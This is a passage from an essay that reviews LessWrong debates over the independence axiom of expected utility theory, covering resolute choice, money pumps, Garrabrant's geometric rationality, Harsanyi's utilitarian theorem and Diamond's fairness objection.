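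*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness. It suggests that rationality applies to each action separately, not to the whole sequence. It also questions whether exploitability proves that an agent is irrational. If it doesn't, someone might violate independence, pay the dollar and still be rational. Ihor's conclusion about independence would then be right even without resolute choice.

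Ihor's reply to Thornley relies on ergodicity economics. An agent that wants to maximise the long-run growth of its wealth prefers, at every stage, to carry out the strategy with the highest growth, so it neither acts against its preferences nor changes them. Ihor thinks the dilemma arises only if we assume that the agent's real preferences are the ones expected utility theory would give it at each stage.

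This works for an agent that never wants to deviate from its plan, but such an agent doesn't need to be resolute. As another commenter pointed out, expected utility maximisers also stick to their plans. To show that the growth maximiser violates independence and is still safe, Ihor needs a case in which the agent would prefer one option on a fresh evaluation but chooses another.

Ihor offered a candidate elsewhere in the comments. In ergodicity economics, the correct way to value a gamble depends on whether wealth multiplies or adds up over the whole process. So an agent might prefer one gamble to another when the component they share is multiplicative, and reverse its preference when that component is additive. Suppose one agent faces the multiplicative component and another faces the additive one, and neither component occurs. The two agents now have the same wealth and the same options,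 but they will choose differently because of processes that neither will go through. Ihor can insist that each agent's preference was stable all along, but then that preference is about more than the wealth the agent can still obtain.

*Money-Pump Arguments* considers agents of roughly this kind, who care whether they reached an outcome by sticking to their plan. Gustafsson asks why they should care once the reasons for the plan no longer apply. This objection is persuasive, but Gustafsson acknowledges that it goes beyond purely formal decision theory, because it restricts what an agent may rationally want. Someone who wants to stick to past plans for their own sake has made no logical mistake.

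Another commenter raised a practical problem with resolute choice. It gives special importance to the moment when the agent fixes its plan. An agent that planned before the draw keeps its gamble, while one with the same preferences that first hears of the choice after the draw takes the $1 million. The planning moment is clear in a textbook problem, because the problem begins there, but ordinary life has no such starting point.

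### Is there a good reason to violate it?

Even if resolute choice made it safe to violate independence, an agent would still need a reason to do so, and the post's attempt to give one for the Allais choices fails. Ihor argues that an agent should consider its total exposure. It can take more risk elsewhere if the shared component is a large safety net, and should be careful if it isn't. But a commenter noticed that people do the opposite. They choose the safe option when the other 89 tickets pay $1 million, and gamble when those tickets pay nothing.

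The post's better argument is that A offers certainty and B does not. Someone who chose B and won nothing would know that they had given up a sure $1 million. Thornley agreed that this can make the choices rational, but denied that they would then violate independence. Winning nothing and feeling terrible is a different outcome from just winning nothing, and once the table lists them separately, the last column is no longer the only difference between the two pairs.

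Ihor objects that this makes the axiom unfalsifiable. If a defender can always redescribe the outcomes, no behaviour will ever count as a violation, and the axiom can't be used to show that anyone has chosen badly. This is a fair objection to unlimited redescription. But Ihor's own reply to Thornley requires that agents' preferences depend on more than what they finally receive. If a defence of resolute choice can allow such preferences, it is hard to see why agents may not also care about disappointment.

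To test whether disappointment explains the choices, one commenter proposed giving the prizes to a charity and never telling the chooser the result, so that they couldn't be disappointed. Thornley knew of no such study. One reader said they would still choose A and D, because a charity without much money could do so much with the first million. That reason can't explain the pattern, since no utility function for money produces it, however steep the function is at the start. If most people answered as this reader did, the disappointment theory would be doubtful, but we still wouldn't know whether they were choosing well.

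The most direct argument for independence appeals to what the agent will prefer once it learns more, rather than to exploitation. The post discusses a 2012 version by Benja Fallenstein, whom Ihor credits with LessWrong's most rigorous defence of expected utility. To apply it to the pump above, suppose the agent is about to learn whether the number is 11 or lower. If it is, the agent will prefer C to D. If it isn't, the agent won't care which it has. Since C will look better or just as good whatever the agent learns, the agent should already prefer C, but the Allais agent prefers D.

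Ihor answers that Fallenstein imagines a being outside time that surveys every possible history and picks a complete plan, which is nothing like a real agent whose gains and losses compound. But as a commenter objected, a resolute chooser also surveys the whole tree and picks a complete plan. The being could also account for compounding, since it knows everything that would follow from each plan.

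### What this means for AI systems

Ihor's argument about AI relies on updateless decision theory, which LessWrong writers developed. An updateless agent decides in advance how to respond to every observation it might make, and still cares about possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Ihor sees this as independent support for dropping the axiom. But an agent that chooses a complete policy still needs a way to compare policies. One commenter argued that an updateless agent satisfies independence when it chooses among policies, because it ranks them with a utility function. Another recalled that the theory's first write-up used expected utility, though only as a placeholder for handling uncertainty about mathematics. A developer could therefore build an AI system that keeps to its plans, pays the driver in the desert and maximises expected utility.

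Another reader asked whether AI agents that satisfy independence would gradually gain control of more resources in a free market. A commenter replied that the answer depends on how one measures success, since agents that maximise expected resources will do well on average, and agents that aim at something else will do well by that other measure. In the repeated coin toss described earlier, agents that stake everything and agents with logarithmic utility both satisfy independence. Those that stake everything have the highest average wealth, but an agent with logarithmic utility will almost certainly end up richer than they do.

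## Can it be rational to prefer a coin toss to either of its outcomes?

Scott Garrabrant's reason for giving up independence is fairness, whereas Ihor's is about risk. Two friends with one concert ticket might prefer tossing a coin for it to giving it to either of them. An expected utility maximiser can't have that preference, because the expected utility of a toss is never higher than the utility of its better outcome. Closed Limelike Curves thinks Garrabrant has described a way for groups to settle disagreements and mislabelled it as a kind of rationality.

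### Multiplying instead of adding

In *Geometric Rationality*, a series of LessWrong posts, Garrabrant (2022) groups several techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average. One is Kelly betting, in which a gambler stakes the share of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. Another is Nash bargaining, which picks the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains.

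Kelly betting doesn't conflict with the VNM axioms, since the gambler with logarithmic utility described earlier bets in just this way. The conflict comes when an agent has several utility functions, as a couple does, or a person with competing desires. Garrabrant calls such an agent geometrically rational if it ranks every lottery L by

G(L) = EU₁(L)^w₁ × EU₂(L)^w₂ × … × EUₙ(L)^wₙ,

where each utility function takes values between 0 and 1 and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. The agent first works out the lottery's ordinary expected utility under each function, then combines the results by multiplying. With a single utility function this is just expected utility theory.

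Suppose the friends are Alice and Bob, and each assigns a utility of 1 to getting the ticket and 0 to missing out. If Alice gets it with probability p, her expected utility is p and Bob's is 1 − p. The arithmetic average is ½ whatever p is, so someone who ranks options by that average is indifferent among all values of p. The geometric average, with equal weights, is √(p(1 − p)). It is 0 if either friend is certain to get the ticket, 0.3 if one has a 90% chance, and 0.5, its maximum, if each has an even chance.

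Preferring the toss violates independence. The geometric rule ranks giving Alice the ticket and giving it to Bob equally. Independence requires that they still rank equally when each is mixed half and half with giving Bob the ticket. But the first mixture is a fair toss and the second just gives Bob the ticket, and the rule ranks the toss higher.

### Where should the couple live?

Garrabrant's own example is a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, who are choosing a home for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob hears of a job in California. They put his chance of getting it at 80%, and they will certainly move if he does. California would suit Bob much better than either city, and Alice about as well as Boston. They decide to live in Atlanta if the job falls through, because Bob already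 benefits so much from the likely move to California.

Garrabrant gives no figures, but in one example that fits, Alice gives Atlanta a utility of 0.6 and Boston and California 0.4 each, while Bob gives Atlanta 0.25, Boston 0.6 and California 1. With equal weights, the product of their utilities is enough to rank the plans.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.150 |
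| Boston | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.374 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.368 |

The last two rows pair each city with the same chance of California, yet that chance reverses the couple's preference between the cities. Adding the utilities would rank Boston higher both times.

A critic might try a money pump, in which the job falls through and someone offers to let the couple live in Boston after all for a penny. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because they still consider the possibility that Bob would have got the job. This is resolute choice again, in a strong form. Garrabrant thinks they should go to Atlanta even if they had never discussed it, because they would have agreed to it if they had.

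A couple that considered only what could still happen could lose money for nothing. If they had first planned to live in Boston should the job fall through, they would pay a penny to change that fallback to Atlanta, and if the job did fall through, they would pay another penny to change it back. They would then live in Boston, as first planned, but be two pennies poorer.

Gustafsson asked of resolute choice why an agent should care about an old plan once the reasons for it have gone. Alice and Bob have a better answer than a lone gambler does. Alice may have agreed to California partly because she would otherwise get Atlanta, and if so, Bob owes her Atlanta. But Garrabrant thinks individuals should treat their own competing desires the same way, and it is harder to see what one desire could owe another.

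### Can an agent be unsure of its own decision?

Closed Limelike Curves objected that randomising "just doesn't even make logical sense". Probabilities describe what someone knows, not how the world is. An agent that has all the information its decision depends on knows what it will do, so the probability of that action is 1. Keeping the probability at 50% would mean ignoring evidence, which violates Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence.

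That is a fair point against an agent that tries to be random by willpower, but it doesn't apply to one that uses a machine. Suppose the friends press a button that makes a sealed device toss a coin and release the ticket to the winner. They don't know the result when they press it, so 50% is the right probability for each. If the device then shows heads, they become certain that Alice has won, and they haven't ignored any information along the way. Closed Limelike Curves allows for this case in a comment, which accepts that people can be unsure what they will do if it depends on information they haven't received. The VNM theorem is about preferences between lotteries, so its defenders can hardly object to an agent choosing one.

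The device does raise a different problem. Once Alice has won, letting her keep the ticket has a geometric average of 0, while another toss has one of 0.5. Friends who reconsidered after each toss would keep tossing, and nobody would get to the concert. They have to stick to the first result, which again takes resoluteness.

### Could Bob pay Alice to move?

The next objection is that Bob still wants to live in Boston after the job falls through, as Closed Limelike Curves pointed out. His promise only means that Boston now comes with an upset Alice. By keeping to the agreement, the couple also miss a chance to both be better off. They should have agreed to move to Boston, with Bob more than making it up to her.

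Whether they can do this depends on how efficiently Bob can compensate Alice. Suppose he can give up 0.25 of his utility to raise hers by the same amount. In Boston she then has 0.65 and he has 0.35, so both are better off than in Atlanta. But if Bob has to give up twice as much as Alice gains, making up her loss of 0.2 would take 0.4 from him, and he gains only 0.35 by moving. Garrabrant agreed that a couple who could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate should maximise the total and compensate each other afterwards. He had picked a big decision so that this wouldn't obviously be possible.

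Even where compensation is possible, it doesn't count against the geometric rule. A deal that raises both people's expected utilities also raises their product, so Garrabrant's couple would sign the author's contract too, an option they had overlooked. With free transfers, the contract has a product of about 0.39, compared with 0.374 for the Atlanta plan.

Another commenter's suggestion is more awkward for Garrabrant. This reader thought it natural for the couple to look at how things turned out and do more for whoever had the worse luck. Bob has just lost California, so he would get Boston, as independence recommends. Garrabrant's couple are fair about what each could expect beforehand, and not everyone will think this kind of fairness is what matters.

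### Is it a preference at all?

Garrabrant asked why, if a couple can't have preferences, Bob can. Closed Limelike Curves replied that it depends on the definition, but that economists would call the couple's rule a social choice function, and that such functions don't behave like preferences. By Gibbard's theorem, the author said, any such function either is inefficient or gives people a reason to lie about what they want. (Dictatorship is an exception, since a dictator has no reason to lie and nobody else's answer matters.)

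Random dictatorship, in which a group draws a name and does whatever that person wants, can be worth its inefficiency because it gives everyone a reason to be honest. Suppose Alice's favourite film is worth 1 to her and 0 to Bob, his is worth 1 to him and 0 to her, and a third film is worth 0.7 to each. Drawing names gives each of them an expected utility of only 0.5. The author objected that the married couple accept this kind of loss for no benefit, because they already know each other's preferences. But the geometric rule differs from random dictatorship. It would choose the third film, because it randomises only when no compromise does better.

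In 2026 Closed Limelike Curves qualified the point, writing that a group may have good reasons, such as limited information or computing power, to use an imperfect procedure, but that people should call it a mechanism and not a preference. Closed Limelike Curves would also replace the name "geometric rationality" with an established one like Nash bargaining, because readers otherwise mistake it for a rival theory of rationality and use it to reject the VNM axioms.

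One exchange under Garrabrant's post supports this. A commenter imagined two AIs, one that wants most of the universe turned into paperclips and one that wants staples. They consider merging into a single AI that maximises the sum of their utilities. If staples had a 51% chance of success and paperclips 49%, the merged AI would make only staples, so the paperclip AI would refuse to merge. The commenter concluded that rational AIs might agree to become an irrational one. Another reader suggested a simpler solution, in which they toss a coin they both trust and then build an AI that maximises the winner's utility function. The randomness is then part of the agreement, and the resulting AI satisfies every axiom.

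*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, a LessWrong post about what minds can develop into, gives an example on the other side. People who care a lot about some event spend money preparing for it, so they have less influence over the economy if it doesn't happen. The economy's preferences therefore depend on how likely the event was, as with the couple and California. Yet economies become steadily better at achieving things. The post offers this only as a possible example, but if it is right, something can violate independence in Garrabrant's way and still be worth studying as an agent, whether or not we call its preferences rational.

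### Harsanyi's theorem

The author's main support for treating groups differently is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Closed Limelike Curves says it shows that the only rational rule for a group is the utilitarian one, which adds up the members' utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, lists three premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the VNM axioms.
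- The group's ranking satisfies them too.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also finds it better, the group prefers it. This is the Pareto condition.

It follows that the group ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities,

W(L) = w₁EU₁(L) + w₂EU₂(L) + … + wₙEUₙ(L),

with positive weights. Mongin (1994) states the theorem for a moral observer instead of a group, with the same result.

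Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example with fruit to prove that a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Ann and Bob both like coconuts least. In one coin toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them a coconut each. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chance of getting each fruit in both tosses, so by the Pareto condition the group is indifferent between them. The group also maximises expected utility, so if it gives two coconuts a utility of 0, its utility for the apple and strawberry together must equal its utility for Ann's apple plus its utility for Bob's strawberry. When only Ann's fruit varies, the group has to follow her ranking, so its utility is hers times some weight, and likewise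 for Bob.

The proof assumes that the group maximises expected utility, which Garrabrant denies. His rule is compatible with the other two premises, at least when nobody's expected utility is zero. The theorem therefore implies that a group which respects its members' preferences must either add up their utilities or violate the axioms, and he has already chosen to violate them. To use the theorem against him, the author needs a separate reason for groups to satisfy independence. The example of the couple who pay two pennies to end up where they started would provide one, if resolute choice doesn't work.

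The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism. Doubling all of Alice's utilities for the concert ticket doesn't change her preferences, but the sum now favours giving it to her. So the author is wrong to call the utilitarian rule "unique", though another of the author's comments more accurately calls it a family of rules.

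Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, gives a reason to multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. If Cookie Monster gets "a bazillion utility" from every cookie, a utilitarian, who adds utilities, should spend almost everything on cookies. Nash bargaining picks the option with the highest product of utilities. Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant scales every product equally, so it doesn't change which option is chosen. However, someone still has to decide what counts as zero for each person, and a different zero can change the answer.

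Garrabrant also proves that for any single problem in which everyone can get something, some set of weights makes a utilitarian agree with the geometric choice. But a utilitarian has to use the same weights for every problem, and no single set reproduces both of the couple's choices. With the figures above, a utilitarian prefers Boston to Atlanta if Alice's utilities count less than 1.75 times as much as Bob's. Given an 80% chance of California, the same utilitarian would choose Atlanta as the fallback only if Alice's utilities counted more than 1.75 times as much as Bob's.

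### Diamond's objection

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the premise about the group's ranking in 1967. Suppose a doctor has one kidney and two patients with an equal claim to it. The utilities are the same as for the concert ticket, so a utilitarian who weights the patients equally is indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the kidney to the first patient. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both patients a fair chance. The doctor is one person with one preference, so nobody can dismiss a preference for the toss as a group's procedure.

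Harsanyi doubted that tossing a coin has any such value. He added that the lottery of birth has already given everyone an equal chance of being either patient. This argument proves too much, because it would equally excuse a doctor who always gave the kidney to the taller patient.

The usual reply is that fairness belongs in the description of the outcome. Losing a fair toss is different from being passed over, and if the doctor treats them as separate outcomes, preferring the toss no longer violates independence. Thornley gave the same reply about disappointment in the Allais choices, and Closed Limelike Curves comes close to it by describing Bob's alternative as Boston with an upset Alice. This reply creates a technical problem, because the VNM theorem requires a ranking of all lotteries over the outcomes, including one in which the first patient is certain to receive a kidney "won in a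 fair toss", which no doctor could arrange.

A commenter applied this reply to the couple, suggesting that they could have a single utility function that follows Bob's preferences if he gets the job and hers if he doesn't. But if the chance of the job had been 20%, they would live in Boston without it, because with the figures above, falling back on Boston has a product of 0.272 and Atlanta only 0.224. Their choice of city would therefore depend on how likely the offer had been, even though Bob has no offer in either case, so the description would have to include that probability too. The couple could then move to Atlanta without violating independence, but the axiom would no longer give them any reason to prefer Boston.
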